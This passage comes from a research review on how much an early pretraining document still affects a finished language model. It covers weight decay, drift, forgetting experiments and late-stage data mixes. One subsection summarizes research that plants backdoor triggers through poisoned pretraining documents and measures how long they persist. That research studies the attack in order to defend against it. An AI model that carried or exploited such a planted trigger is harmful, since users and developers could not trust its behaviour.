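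Because the effect of the questions always faded faster than the updates, Bordt and colleagues propose using the surviving share as an upper limit on how much of an early document's effect remains in a large model. The limit can be calculated from the learning-rate schedule and the strength of weight decay, without training a model. For OLMo-7B, updates from the first 40% of the run had shrunk to almost nothing by the end. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, the same was true of the first 10%, assuming Meta used a weight decay of 0.1.

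These figures describe updates, and applying them to text relies on a pattern the team demonstrated in their smallest model. They also warn that random strings and other uniquely identifiable text may fade differently from benchmark questions. That seems likely, since Jagielski and colleagues found that unusual examples fade more slowly.

One of their results conflicts with Hubble's. When models received copies at random positions throughout the run, questions whose copies were spread evenly had a larger effect than questions whose copies fell mostly near the end. The team takes this as evidence that spaced repetition helps a model remember. The Hubble model, however, memorized more when all the copies came in the last quarter of training.

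The designs differ, since random placement rarely puts all of a question's copies near the end. The analysis may also matter, because the team averaged over different numbers of copies and sorted questions by the average position of their copies. If they pooled the questions before sorting, those with 144 copies would almost all land in the middle, because the average of many random positions is close to 0.5. Those questions also had the largest effect, so they could have produced a peak in the middle by themselves.

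### Drift

Later text can erase an earlier update without any weight decay. A model with a single weight is enough to show how. Let the loss on one batch be

loss = ½h (θ − θ*)²

Here θ* is the value of the weight that gives the lowest loss on that batch, and h is the curvature, which sets how quickly the loss rises as the weight moves away from θ*. The gradient is h(θ − θ*), so one step of plain gradient descent gives

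new θ = (1 − ηh) θ + ηh θ*

The step moves the weight a fraction ηh of the way toward the batch's best value. It also multiplies the earlier batches' contributions by (1 − ηh), just as weight decay multiplies them by (1 − ηλ).

Suppose a weight starts at 0 and trains on a batch whose best value is 1, with h = 1 and η = 0.1. One step moves the weight to 0.1 and lowers the loss on that batch from 0.5 to 0.405. Another 20 steps on other batches, whose best value is 0, bring the weight back to about 0.012 and raise the loss on the first batch to 0.488. About seven-eighths of the gain is lost, even without weight decay.

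In a real model, the best value of one weight for a given batch depends on all the other weights, which keep changing. For example, an early update might adjust how one layer uses the output of the layer below it. If later training changes that output, the adjustment no longer helps. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) calls this movement of θ* minimizer drift.

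If the best value for the first batch has moved from 1 to −1 by the end of the run, the remaining 0.012 of the update is in the wrong direction. It raises the loss on that batch from 0.5 to 0.512. An update can therefore remain in the weights without helping the model predict the text it came from, and can even make predictions of that text slightly worse.

Bergsma and colleagues assume that the rate of drift is proportional to the learning rate times the curvature. The total drift affecting an update is the sum of this rate over the rest of the run, so it is greatest for the earliest updates.

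Their clearest evidence comes from two models with 3.9 billion parameters. They trained both on the same 18 billion tokens, with the same learning rates, weight decay and batch size. One model started from random parameters, and the other from a checkpoint that had already trained on 900 billion tokens. The weighted-sum calculation gives corresponding updates the same weight in both runs, so it can't explain any difference in how well the two models retained a batch.

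The team then measured each finished model's loss on every batch it had trained on and plotted the losses by batch position to produce a training re-evaluation curve (TREC). For the model that started from a checkpoint, the curve closely matched the weighted sum, with the lowest loss on the batches whose updates counted most. For the model that started from random weights, the curve matched the weighted sum only near the very end, and earlier batches had lost most of their benefit. This difference is expected from drift, because a new model's weights have much further to move.

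Bergsma and colleagues inferred drift from the shapes of the curves, using a formula with an exponent fitted to the data. They didn't measure where any batch's best weights were. The experiment shows that something besides weight decay reduces the effect of early text, and drift is a plausible explanation.

Another experiment by Bordt and colleagues suggests that later text causes the fading. When they continued training on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly instead of on new text, the model's advantage on the inserted questions stopped shrinking while it was still measurable. This may explain why some earlier studies, which trained for many epochs on one dataset, found that forgetting levels off. Pretraining runs that repeat their data might also preserve more of their early text's effect, but they repeat trillions of tokens, so far more varied text would still change the weights.

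### Randomness

An effect can become very small without disappearing, and whether someone can still detect it depends on how much they know about the training run. Jagielski and colleagues showed this by removing randomness from training. An attacker who knows every training example and the order of the batches can then train two copies of the model, one with a particular example and one without it, and see which copy matches the original.

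They tried this on a small classifier of clothing images, and the attack was still right 97% of the time dozens of epochs after the model last trained on the example. They expect the 3% of errors to come from small, unavoidable variations in the graphics chips' arithmetic.

They also proved that forgetting never happens when an algorithm estimates the average of a dataset by deterministic gradient descent, one example at a time. Each step replaces the estimate θ with (1 − 2η)θ + 2ηx, where x is the next example. If two datasets differ in one example, their estimates differ once the algorithm reaches that example, and every later step multiplies the gap by (1 − 2η). With η = 0.01, a thousand steps shrink the gap to about two billionths of its original size. The gap never reaches zero, so an attacker with exact arithmetic could always tell the two runs apart.

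Random sampling changes the result. In their second proof, two runs start from the same point, but one trains on an example v and the other on its opposite, −v. Both then continue for k steps on examples that the algorithm draws at random from a normal distribution with covariance Σ, and the attacker doesn't know which ones it drew. The proof uses the Rényi divergence, which measures how easily anyone could tell which of two distributions a model came from. Zero means that no attack can do better than guessing. The divergence of order α between the two runs is at most

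(2α/k) vᵀΣ⁻¹v

The last part, vᵀΣ⁻¹v, is the squared length of v measured in standard deviations of the data. If v is three standard deviations long and α is 2, the limit is 0.36 after 100 steps and 0.0036 after 10,000. The limit is higher for more extreme examples, which is consistent with the team's experiments. They caution that real data may not follow a normal distribution, so the proof offers an intuition but doesn't predict how fast a real model forgets.

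The proofs by Jagielski and colleagues suggest that later updates make an early document's effect small, while randomness determines how small it must be before nobody can detect it. This differs slightly from their conclusion that unknown randomness causes forgetting. In both settings, later steps shrink the average difference between the two runs by the same factor, (1 − 2η). Random sampling adds variation between runs, which soon becomes much larger than that difference. The developer of a language model, who has the training data and its exact order, could therefore in principle detect traces that no outsider could.

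The effect isn't guaranteed to shrink, either. Jagielski and colleagues constructed a counterexample with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a fixed number of clusters, each represented by its centre. Their data had three groups of points on a line, centred near −1, 0.03 and 1, but they allowed only two clusters, so the algorithm had to merge the middle group with one of the others.

The algorithm first received ten points from each outer group, with or without one extra point at −0.01. Without the extra point, the two centres were close to −1 and 1, and the middle group was slightly nearer to the right-hand one. The extra point moved the left-hand centre to about −0.91, which made the middle group slightly nearer to the left. The algorithm then received 100 points from every group. The middle group joined the nearer cluster and pulled its centre closer, so the additional data didn't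 reverse the assignment. An attacker could tell with 97% accuracy whether the extra point had been included.

A single early example can have a permanent effect if it decides between two stable outcomes. The team designed this case so that one point among 21 would decide a nearly even choice. A typical pretraining document is a tiny part of one batch among many thousands, so it is much less likely to decide the outcome.

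The paper's own language-model experiment found no lasting trace of early canaries, but the paper notes that its attacks couldn't use the path training took. A better attack might show that some early examples have a longer-lasting effect.

### The optimizer and the learning rate

The speed of forgetting also depends on the training algorithm. Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, removed one batch from their training data and trained a model without it. They then resumed training from various checkpoints and put the batch back in at a chosen step. With AdamW, the loss on the batch dropped sharply just after the model trained on it, then rose again quickly. With AdEMAMix, their proposed improvement, the drop was less sharp, the loss rose more slowly, and the batch had a larger effect on the finished model.

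AdamW updates a model using an average of past gradients, and at its usual setting about half the weight of that average falls on the last six steps. AdEMAMix adds a second average, with half its weight spread over about the last 6,930 steps. With AdEMAMix, a batch's gradient therefore keeps contributing to updates for thousands of steps after the model trains on it, which partly offsets the fading of its effect.

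Forgetting takes thousands of steps, so an average over a few steps makes little difference to it, while an average over thousands can slow it down. This probably explains two findings that seem to conflict with that slowing. Jagielski and colleagues found that changing the momentum setting, which controls the usual short average, had little effect on how fast their image classifier forgot examples. Bergsma and colleagues found that large changes to AdamW's averaging settings hardly changed the shape of their curves.

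Pagliardini and colleagues warn that slowing forgetting by keeping old gradients for thousands of steps may be a problem when a model needs to adapt quickly to a sudden change in its data. Mid-training makes this kind of change when it switches to a new mix of text.

With both algorithms, the models remembered later batches better. The learning rate followed a cosine decay, and Pagliardini and colleagues suggest this decay may mainly determine how fast the models forget a batch. But later batches also had fewer training steps after them, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

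Raising or lowering the learning rate throughout training might make little difference, as Jagielski and colleagues found with an image classifier. A higher rate strengthens an example's own update, but it also strengthens the later updates that erase it.

### How readily a model takes in new text

A document's lasting effect also depends on how strongly the model first learns it, which changes during pretraining. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training Pythia models from checkpoints at 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps. They inserted 256-token passages from web pages published after the models' training data ended, and repeated them at regular intervals. They then prompted each model with part of a passage and measured the longest stretch it reproduced exactly, up to 64 tokens.

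Later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches. A larger model trained on each passage 20 times also reproduced more than a smaller model trained on each passage 40 times. This may be because a better language model can already predict more of an ordinary passage, so it has less to learn. The team tested this by shuffling the tokens of each passage, which removed nearly all its predictable structure. The models usually reproduced less of the shuffled passages, but later checkpoints still did better than earlier ones. The team suggests that models may learn general ways to store arbitrary text by training on things like web addresses and random identifiers.

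A single exposure to a passage had little effect. When Huang and colleagues inserted each passage once, in a batch of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 tokens, and this peak came roughly 25 to 100 steps later. Larger batches reduced the number of tokens further, and the original pretraining used batches of 1,024.

They also examined rare sequences from the original training data that the same model could recite. These were templates, slight variations of other texts, or predictable patterns such as numbered lists. A checkpoint saved before the model reached the sequence could sometimes already produce it. This supports the view that passages a model can recite after one exposure are usually easy to predict or have copies elsewhere in the training data.

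Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found that as pretraining progressed, knowledge entropy fell and models became worse at acquiring new knowledge and at keeping what they had. Knowledge entropy measures how widely a model draws on the vectors stored in its feed-forward layers, which researchers often describe as its memory. It is high when many vectors contribute to the model's predictions and low when a few dominate. When the team increased the activity of the little-used vectors, the models did better at both acquiring and keeping knowledge, which is some evidence that the narrower use of memory was a cause.

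Both studies find that the same new text affects a model differently at different points in pretraining, but they disagree about whether later checkpoints learn it better, most likely because they measured different things. As pretraining continues, a model can get better at repeating a passage word for word after 20 exposures while getting worse at learning facts that it can use in other contexts. The range of checkpoints may also matter, because Huang and colleagues tested none after step 80,000 of 143,000, and their trend might not continue through the rest of the run.

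Lesci and colleagues' results seem closer to Kim's, since training on a text had the strongest immediate effect early in the run. However, they attribute this to the higher learning rate, and they measured how much the model's prediction of a text improved. A later checkpoint might improve less but still reproduce more of the text, because it could already predict the text better before training on it.

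If Huang and colleagues are right about exact wording, the model reproduces less of an early document at first and then has longer to forget it. Early facts may do better, if Kim and colleagues are right, but the model can still forget them during the rest of the run.

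## What survives after the wording is forgotten

Most of the experiments so far measured memory of a document's wording, by testing how well a model predicts a passage or whether it can recite it. A document may still influence the model after that memory fades. The model might keep a fact that the document stated, or respond differently to a particular phrase. It might also keep an internal trace of the text that further training could bring back.

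Whether a text looks forgotten depends partly on the test. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), the share of training sequences that a model could complete word for word grew with the length of the prompt, so a model that can't reproduce a passage from a short prompt may do so from a longer one. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of private information in fine-tuned models, calls information "hidden" when direct prompts rarely recover it. It adds that low recovery shows neither that the information is gone nor that the model still stores it intact.

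### Invented facts

A pretrained model already knows many real facts, so it's hard to tell which document taught it any one of them. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by having GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed pretraining OLMo models from saved checkpoints and added the passages to some of the batches.

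Forty of the passages appeared once each. Another forty appeared ten times each in identical wording, with 100 steps between copies, and the remaining forty appeared ten times each in ten different wordings. After 1,000 steps the team stopped inserting passages and continued training on ordinary text for 1,500 more.

For each passage, the team measured the log-probability that the model gave to the correct endings of 15 incomplete sentences. Five were taken word for word from the passage, five were paraphrases of those sentences, and five required the model to combine details from different parts of the passage. For example, the Mars passage mentions embassies on two of Jupiter's moons and, separately, a Mars–Ganymede Pact. To complete one sentence in the last group, the model must name the agreement that came out of diplomacy with Jupiter's moons.

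The log-probability of the correct endings jumped each time the model trained on a passage, then fell until the next copy. Exact sentences gained the most, paraphrases gained less, and endings that required combining sentences gained the least. When the ten copies were worded differently, the gap between exact sentences and paraphrases almost disappeared. Ten identical copies produced larger gains on all the tests, but those gains faded faster. About a thousand steps after the last copy, the gains from identical and reworded copies were roughly equal.

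To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the total gain that remained at each later step. This share fell in a nearly straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last peak:

share lost between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

Here a is the decay constant. If a is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the original gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. Forgetting is therefore fast at first and then much slower.

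The team calls this a power law, but the formula describes a logarithmic decline. A logarithmic line reaches zero at a definite point, while a power law only gets closer to it. The team extended the lines to estimate when each gain would be entirely lost, so a different curve could have given a much later point or none at all.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with training resumed after 500 billion tokens. The share left after 1,500 steps is calculated from the team's fitted lines.

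| Ten copies | Test sentences | Decay constant | Share of gain left after 1,500 steps | Estimated point of total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same wording | Exact | 0.25 | 31% | 105 billion tokens |
| Same wording | Paraphrased | 0.25 | 30% | 95 billion |
| Same wording | Combining | 0.20 | 30% | 209 billion |
| Different wordings | Exact | 0.21 | 33% | 234 billion |
| Different wordings | Paraphrased | 0.23 | 26% | 87 billion |
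| Different wordings | Combining | 0.15 | 31% | 759 billion |

The model's gain on the paraphrases faded at about the same rate as its gain on the exact sentences, so there is no evidence here that the meaning of a passage outlasted its wording.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the ability to combine facts builds up most slowly but resists forgetting better. The decay constants mostly support this, although at the latest checkpoint, with differently worded copies, the combining sentences faded slightly faster than the exact ones. But after 1,500 steps, every kind of sentence had kept about the same share of its gain. The combining sentences show an advantage only when the fitted lines are extended well past the end of the experiment, and their lines fitted the data least well. They had also gained less to begin with, so the same share is a smaller amount.

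A model that learns exact sentences from identical copies is estimated to lose them completely about 25,000 steps after the last copy. That is nearly 17 times longer than the team measured, but it is plausible, because the OLMo model of the same size that Bordt and colleagues tested lost most of its gain on leaked questions over as many steps. Those 25,000 steps cover 105 billion tokens, which is less than 2% of the pretraining text in a run as long as Olmo 3's. A fact that appeared ten times early in such a run and never again would probably leave almost no trace by the end.

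Chang's team repeated the experiment at checkpoints trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The immediate gain from each passage was no larger at the later checkpoints, even with the same learning rate at all three. By contrast, later checkpoints repeated exact wording better in Huang's experiments and acquired knowledge less well in Kim's. Chang's team may have found neither trend because they measured small changes in probability.

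Identical copies faded more slowly at the last checkpoint, with a decay constant of 0.20 for exact sentences, compared with about 0.25 at the two earlier checkpoints. The difference disappeared when the learning rate was the same at all three, so the team attributes it to the lower learning rate late in the run.

Batch size also had a large effect. When the team cut it from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimated point at which the model completely forgot exact sentences fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Much of this difference arises because the smaller batches spread the same number of tokens over 16 times as many steps. Measured in steps, the point fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000.

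Chang and colleagues suggest that a model learns a fact by accumulating small gains from repeated mentions, provided each mention arrives before the gain from the last one has disappeared. They call the longest interval between mentions that still allows this the learnability threshold. If mentions are further apart, the model never accumulates enough to state the fact, however long it trains. This would explain why models know popular facts much better than obscure ones. It also means that an early document's contribution to a model's factual knowledge depends mostly on whether later documents repeat the same facts.

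The threshold is a hypothesis, and the team expects it to vary with the kind of fact and with how many related facts the data contains. They also never asked the models questions about the invented facts. A model can assign a higher probability to the right ending and still answer wrongly, so the experiment can't show how long the passages would have affected the answers a user sees.

### Text that disappears and returns

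Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, studied text that models had trained on only once. They used the 1-billion-weight Pythia model and Amber, an open model with 7 billion weights, and excluded repetitive text that a compression program could shrink by a fifth or more. They prompted a series of checkpoints with 32 tokens of a sequence from early in training and compared the model's next 64 tokens with the real ones. They measured the difference by edit distance, the fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

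The distance between the model's output and the real text didn't increase steadily. From one checkpoint to the next, it shrank about as often as it grew. Some sequences that Pythia couldn't reproduce at 10,000 steps came out almost word for word at a later checkpoint, although the model hadn't trained on them again. The team calls these latent memories.

To test whether the text was still in the weights, the team selected sequences for which the model's output was more than 50 edits away from the real text at 10,000 steps but came within 10 edits at some point in the next 10,000. They added small random numbers to every weight of the 10,000-step checkpoint, repeated this 200 times, and kept the output closest to the real text. The altered models reproduced the sequences about as well as the checkpoint at 19,000 steps did.

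The same procedure didn't recover sequences that the model had trained on but never memorized, or sequences that it hadn't reached yet. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model didn't recover the latent sequences. But the model's loss on the latent sequences was much lower than on the other two groups, so a simple loss test can reveal them.

The team thinks that these memories are stable and that later training disturbs them only as random noise would. They add that this explanation needs further experiments and that they tested only two models. The evidence is also limited because the vast majority of sequences weren't memorized at either of the first two checkpoints, so the lack of a downward trend mostly shows that text the model never memorized stays unmemorized. The measurements began at 10,000 steps, so they would have missed much of any rapid forgetting before that.

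Some of the text may also have had near-copies in the training data. The team removed sequences that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with other training text, but shorter overlaps could remain. Both examples they print look like boilerplate. One is an automatic message in Spanish from an Ubuntu help channel, and the other is a blog's disclaimer about product claims. The disclaimer's standard wording is under 30 tokens by a rough count, so the same disclaimer on another blog would have passed the filter. The weak effect of single exposures in Huang and colleagues' experiments also suggests that near-copies helped the model learn at least some of these sequences.

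The controls don't rule out explanations other than memory of a particular document, because the team chose the latent sequences for being reproduced at a later checkpoint and didn't choose the control sequences that way. A better comparison would use text that a later checkpoint can reproduce without having trained on it. If random noise also brought out that text at an earlier checkpoint, the effect would have little to do with memory of a particular document.

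Even if every latent sequence appeared only once, there may be a simpler explanation than a stable hidden memory. In a word-for-word test, one wrong token can change the rest of the output, so a tiny change in probability can raise the edit distance from 5 to 60. Sequences that the model can only just reproduce would then appear and disappear in its output as the weights shift. Their low loss also fits this explanation. A developer who checks only whether the final model recites a private text could miss one that a slightly different version of the model would recite.

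### Traces of training order

A model may also keep some record of when it learned things. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, looked for one in activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They replaced each person's name with a random alias so the model couldn't use what it already knew about them.

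They then gave the finished model questions about the aliases in a form it hadn't trained on, and recorded its activations. The average activations for the six sets fell along a straight line, in the order the model had trained on them. In four separate runs with different data, the lines were roughly parallel, which suggests that this direction already existed in the pretrained model.

The averages could line up even if individual aliases were hard to tell apart, so the team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to tell aliases in the first set from aliases in the last. The probe was right more than 90% of the time on aliases it hadn't been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. Sets next to each other in the order were harder to separate, especially the oldest ones. When the team trained the model on an earlier set again, that set moved to the recent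 end of the line.

The signal was also fairly durable. The team trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, which didn't reward keeping the sets distinct. After these roughly 15,000 steps, more than in all of the original fine-tuning, the probe's accuracy had fallen to about 63% but was still above chance. All of the later text repeated the same facts, so the experiment doesn't show how well the signal would survive training on unrelated text.

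Individual examples left a much weaker trace. In another test, every alias appeared in both of two training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes correctly identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and even that signal vanished after mixed training. The model kept a lasting trace of when it had learned about a subject, but not of when it had seen a particular sentence about that subject.

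The record seems to reflect repetition as well as time. Training on one set for 15 epochs instead of 5 moved it further toward the recent end, so a heavily repeated subject can look more recent than it is. Matching the sets on simpler properties that might explain the signal, such as the size of the activations or the model's confidence in its answers, reduced the probes' accuracy only slightly in most cases.

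Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model to identify which of two training stages an alias came from. It was right about 80% of the time on new aliases, so the model can at least access this information. They didn't find that models use it in ordinary operation. They suggest that a model might use it to recognize facts a developer had inserted recently, but they didn't test this.

The result is hard to apply to pretraining. The largest model the team tested had 8 billion weights, and they used a constant learning rate and left out weight decay, one of the two main causes of fading. The model finished training on the first set only about 2,000 steps before the end of the sequence. The team thinks it may be possible to recover the order of a model's pretraining data using the same direction, but leaves that to future work.

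### Planted triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. Researchers create backdoors by planting documents in the training data, to study how attackers might do so and how to prevent it. Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, a backdoor is also a fairly clean test of whether an effect on behaviour survives later training.

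Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, spread the planted documents at random through their full pretraining runs, so those runs can't show whether early or late placement matters. To study how the trigger's effect fades, they resumed a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model from halfway through its original run. They planted documents until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued training on ordinary text for at least 1,700 steps.

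The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how Souly and colleagues had arranged the planted documents. With one arrangement, the trigger lost its effect faster at first than with another, but worked more reliably after 3,000 steps. The researchers compared only three arrangements, so they don't claim to know what makes a backdoor last. They think continued training on clean text may eventually remove backdoors in some settings.

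Three thousand steps is about 2% of Pythia's original run, which had more than 70,000 steps left at the point where the team resumed it. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoor can keep working for a few thousand steps after the model stops seeing the documents that planted it, but not whether one planted that early would still work at the end of the run. The team also didn't test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

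### From artificial text to an ordinary essay

These results suggest that a document can go on affecting a model's predictions after the model can no longer recite it, and that effects on facts and triggered behaviour can last for at least thousands of steps. But the invented facts faded about as fast as the wording of the sentences that stated them. The evidence that effects last through a whole pretraining run is weak, except where other documents repeat the same content.

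Backdoors and traces of training order may have lasted because removing them would have barely reduced the loss on later text. Ordinary text doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, so the model's response to the trigger barely affects the loss. Krasheninnikov's team gives a similar explanation for the traces of training order. Such effects can still fade as the rest of the weights change, which would fit the slow weakening of the backdoors.

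An ordinary essay is harder to test than invented names and trigger phrases, which appear nowhere else. Its style and arguments overlap with those of thousands of other documents, so later text may strengthen or weaken what the model learned from it, and it would be hard to tell which document was responsible. Chang's combining sentences come closest to testing whether a model has absorbed an argument, because the model must connect several statements in new words. Those sentences showed the smallest gains. The models that Tice and colleagues trained on text about AI provide better evidence of a change in general behaviour, but they can't be used to isolate the effect of a single essay.

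## How developers use selected text at the end of a run

Many developers save some of their best text for the end of the run and raise its share of the mix there, usually while the learning rate falls. Good text is scarce, and Glorioso, Anthony and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Zamba*, as an intuition, that a model benefits more from a small amount of it in a short stage with a rapidly falling learning rate than from the same text spread over the whole run. By their account, MiniCPM's developers published the first open description of the method, and Nvidia's Nemotron and an early OLMo model followed.

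### From choosing sources to averaging checkpoints

Developers first have to decide which sources deserve extra weight, usually by running short trials. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta tested a dataset by taking a half-trained model with 8 billion weights and lowering its learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens. The dataset being tested supplied 30% of the text, and the usual mix supplied the rest.

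Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, call their smaller version of this test a microanneal. They typically mixed a source of maths text with a similar amount of general web text. They then trained a model with 7 billion weights on the mixture after its pretraining, lowering the learning rate to zero. They scored each trial on 200 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Nineteen trials used 130 billion tokens in total.

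The form of the text made a large difference. The model solved 28.5% of the problems before any late training and 25.0% after a trial on synthetic problems with solutions written as code. After a trial on similar problems that another model had rewritten in plain language, it solved 65.5%, although that trial also used about twice as many tokens.

A developer who runs a single small trial can pick the wrong source. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (Ostapenko, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2025) compared real medical web pages that a quality classifier picked with medical web pages that a language model rephrased, in late training stages of 2.1 billion to 75 billion tokens. The rephrased pages did better in short stages and the real pages did better in long ones. The team suspects that the rephrased text was too uniform to remain useful,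 and found that it contained fewer distinct word sequences. Apart from the baseline, each result comes from one run, so the exact stage length at which the real pages became better is uncertain.

Developers next decide how much of the late mix should be new text. Glorioso and colleagues used 40% new text and 60% replay of the original pretraining mix. Ostapenko and colleagues settled on 10% new text after a search on their medical data. Scarce text doesn't seem to need a large share. In one of the OLMo 2 trials, a mixture of about one-third maths raised the school maths score from 28.5 to 63.5, and diluting the same maths to roughly a tenth of the mixture still raised it to 61.0.

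Repeating the scarce text helped a little. Two copies of the maths raised the score to 66.0, and four copies gave 65.0. Walsh and colleagues used four copies each of their Wikipedia text, question-and-answer pages and maths in their longest late stage, which was 300 billion tokens.

Developers then choose how the learning rate should fall. For OLMo 2, it fell to zero in a straight line. Glorioso and colleagues first raised the rate again from zero, which worked better than continuing from its level at the end of pretraining, and then lowered it exponentially:

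ηₜ = A e^(−t/(0.25T)) + B

Here t is the step within the late stage, T is the number of steps in the stage, and A and B are constants that make the rate start at 0.00011 and end at 0.0000001. The rate falls to 36% of its starting level after a quarter of the stage and to 12% halfway through, whereas a linear decay to zero would leave it at 75% and 50%. Text in the second half of Zamba's late stage therefore changed the weights very little. The team still found that this schedule outperformed a linear one.

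According to the *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025), Trillion Labs lowered the learning rate of its Korean-focused model only to a tenth of its peak. It also cut weight decay from 0.1 to 0.033 for the late stage of training, which slows the shrinking of the weights learned earlier.

In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did not decay the learning rate when they trained Loopie, a pair of models that apply each layer twice. They held it at its peak through the late stage because they reasoned that a falling rate would reduce the influence of their best text just when the model reached it.

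Some developers finish by averaging the weights of several checkpoints. Meta averaged checkpoints from the late stage of one run. Walsh and colleagues ran the late stage three times on the same text in different orders and averaged the three resulting models. They tried this on six mixes and write that the average always matched or beat the best single run. Their scores include one clear exception, a mix where averaging lowered the school maths score from 60.5 to 43.0.

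The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging three models that had trained on slightly different text. Averaging cuts a document's direct effect on the weights to about a third if only one of the models trained on it, and leaves the effect at roughly its usual size if all three did.

### Published recipes

The table shows the late stage in seven published recipes. Where developers repeated the stage to average the results, the token count is for each repetition.

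| Model | Late tokens | Late mix | Learning rate | Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 40 million, as printed | More text from the best sources, especially maths and code | Linear to zero | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Zamba 7B, 2024 | About 50 billion | 60% replay; 40% from over 100 maths, code, instruction and synthetic datasets | Raised again, then exponential to near zero | Glorioso and colleagues |
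| OLMo 2, 2025 | 50 billion (7B); 100 billion and 300 billion (13B, 32B) | 47–52% filtered web pages, 11–21% maths, 11–17% instructions, 15–26% reference works and question-and-answer text | Linear to zero | Walsh and colleagues |
| Trillion 7B, 2025 | 200 billion | Top 20% of English and top 10% of other languages by quality score | Down to a tenth of peak | *Trillion 7B Technical Report* |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | 100 billion | Includes 20% code, 19% maths, 9% synthetic question-and-answer text, 5% instructions | Restarts at about 0.0002 (7B) | *Olmo 3* |
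| Loopie, July 2026 | 1.26 trillion | 28% instruction-style text, 22% specialized synthetic text, 21% code, 18% rewritten web pages, 10% maths, 2% web pages | Constant | Gao and colleagues |
| Instella-MoE, September 2026 | 100–104 billion | Olmo 3's late mix, plus two variants with more science and reasoning text | Linear decay from 0.0002 | *Instella-MoE Technical Report* |

Meta's figure of 40 million tokens looks odd because, at 16 million tokens per batch, it amounts to two or three steps. That leaves almost no room to decay the learning rate gradually or average checkpoints. The figure may be a misprint, since the same team used 40 billion tokens for its trial runs.

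Meta also changed its mix of text during the main run, before the final stage. It raised the share of non-English and mathematical text, cut back sources it had come to consider poor, and added more recent web pages toward the end to bring the model's knowledge up to date. A page could therefore appear late in Llama 3's run simply because it was new.

In some runs, the late stage has grown from a short finish into a large part of training. It took up roughly the last 5% of tokens for Zamba in 2024, the last 10% for Trillion 7B in 2025, and about the last 36% for Loopie in 2026. The Loopie figure is based on a first stage of 2.28 trillion tokens, which means the selected mix began at position 0.64. Gao and colleagues also give the first stage as 3 trillion tokens, which would put the start of the late mix at 0.70.

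Other developers have kept the stage short. Olmo 3's late mix began about 98% of the way through the run, and Instella-MoE used the same amount of text a year later. The evidence that the stage is getting longer comes mostly from Loopie, an unusual recipe from one team.

The word "late" is also less useful for describing Loopie's recipe. Its first stage was four passes over 570 billion tokens of text that had already passed a strict quality filter, so little of the run used ordinary, unselected pages. After the late mix, the team trained the model on another 2 trillion tokens of instructions, reasoning, code and maths. They call this supervised pre-training and count it as part of post-training, although it is as big as all of Trillion 7B's pretraining. In total, more than 3 trillion tokens of mostly instructional and technical text followed the first stage.

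### What the late mixes contain

Nearly every late mix includes maths, and most of it is synthetic. OLMo 2's maths collection holds 10.7 billion tokens, about 99% of which come from problems, solutions and textbooks that language models wrote or rewrote. The Olmo 3 team reused this collection as a tenth of its own late mix. Code from public repositories made up another tenth, and synthetic Python a further tenth.

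Question-and-answer text often starts as something a person wrote. One Olmo 3 source consists of flashcards made from Reddit posts, averaging about 58 tokens each, and another consists of reading-comprehension questions made from Wikipedia articles. Loopie's mix has almost nine times as many tokens of rewritten web pages as of original ones. Someone's writing can therefore reach the end of a run after another model has reworded it, shortened it considerably, and dropped the parts that didn't fit the new format.

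The OLMo 2 team also included Wikipedia, textbooks from the related Wikibooks project, and academic papers. These mixes usually include instruction data, which pairs tasks with good answers, much like the conversations used in post-training.

Ordinary human-written web prose had a substantial share of the earlier mixes:

- Zamba's late mix was about 45% general web pages, if the replay kept the proportions of the original mix.
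- Filtered web pages made up 47% to 52% of OLMo 2's late mixes.
- For Olmo 3 the share was below 47%, because maths, code, question-and-answer text and instructions took the other 53%. The remainder also included reasoning text.
- Only 2% of Loopie's late mix was original, general-purpose web text, and some of that was machine-translated into English. Another 10% was mathematical pages from the web.

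Gao and colleagues write that they included the 2% so that the model would still train on natural web text during the late stage. The stage is so large that 2% of it is 25 billion tokens, about as much original web text as the late mix of OLMo 2's 7-billion-weight model contained.

### How a page gets selected

Most of these pages enter the late mix without a person reading them. Developers usually have a large language model grade a sample of pages, then train a small model to predict those grades and use it to score the rest.

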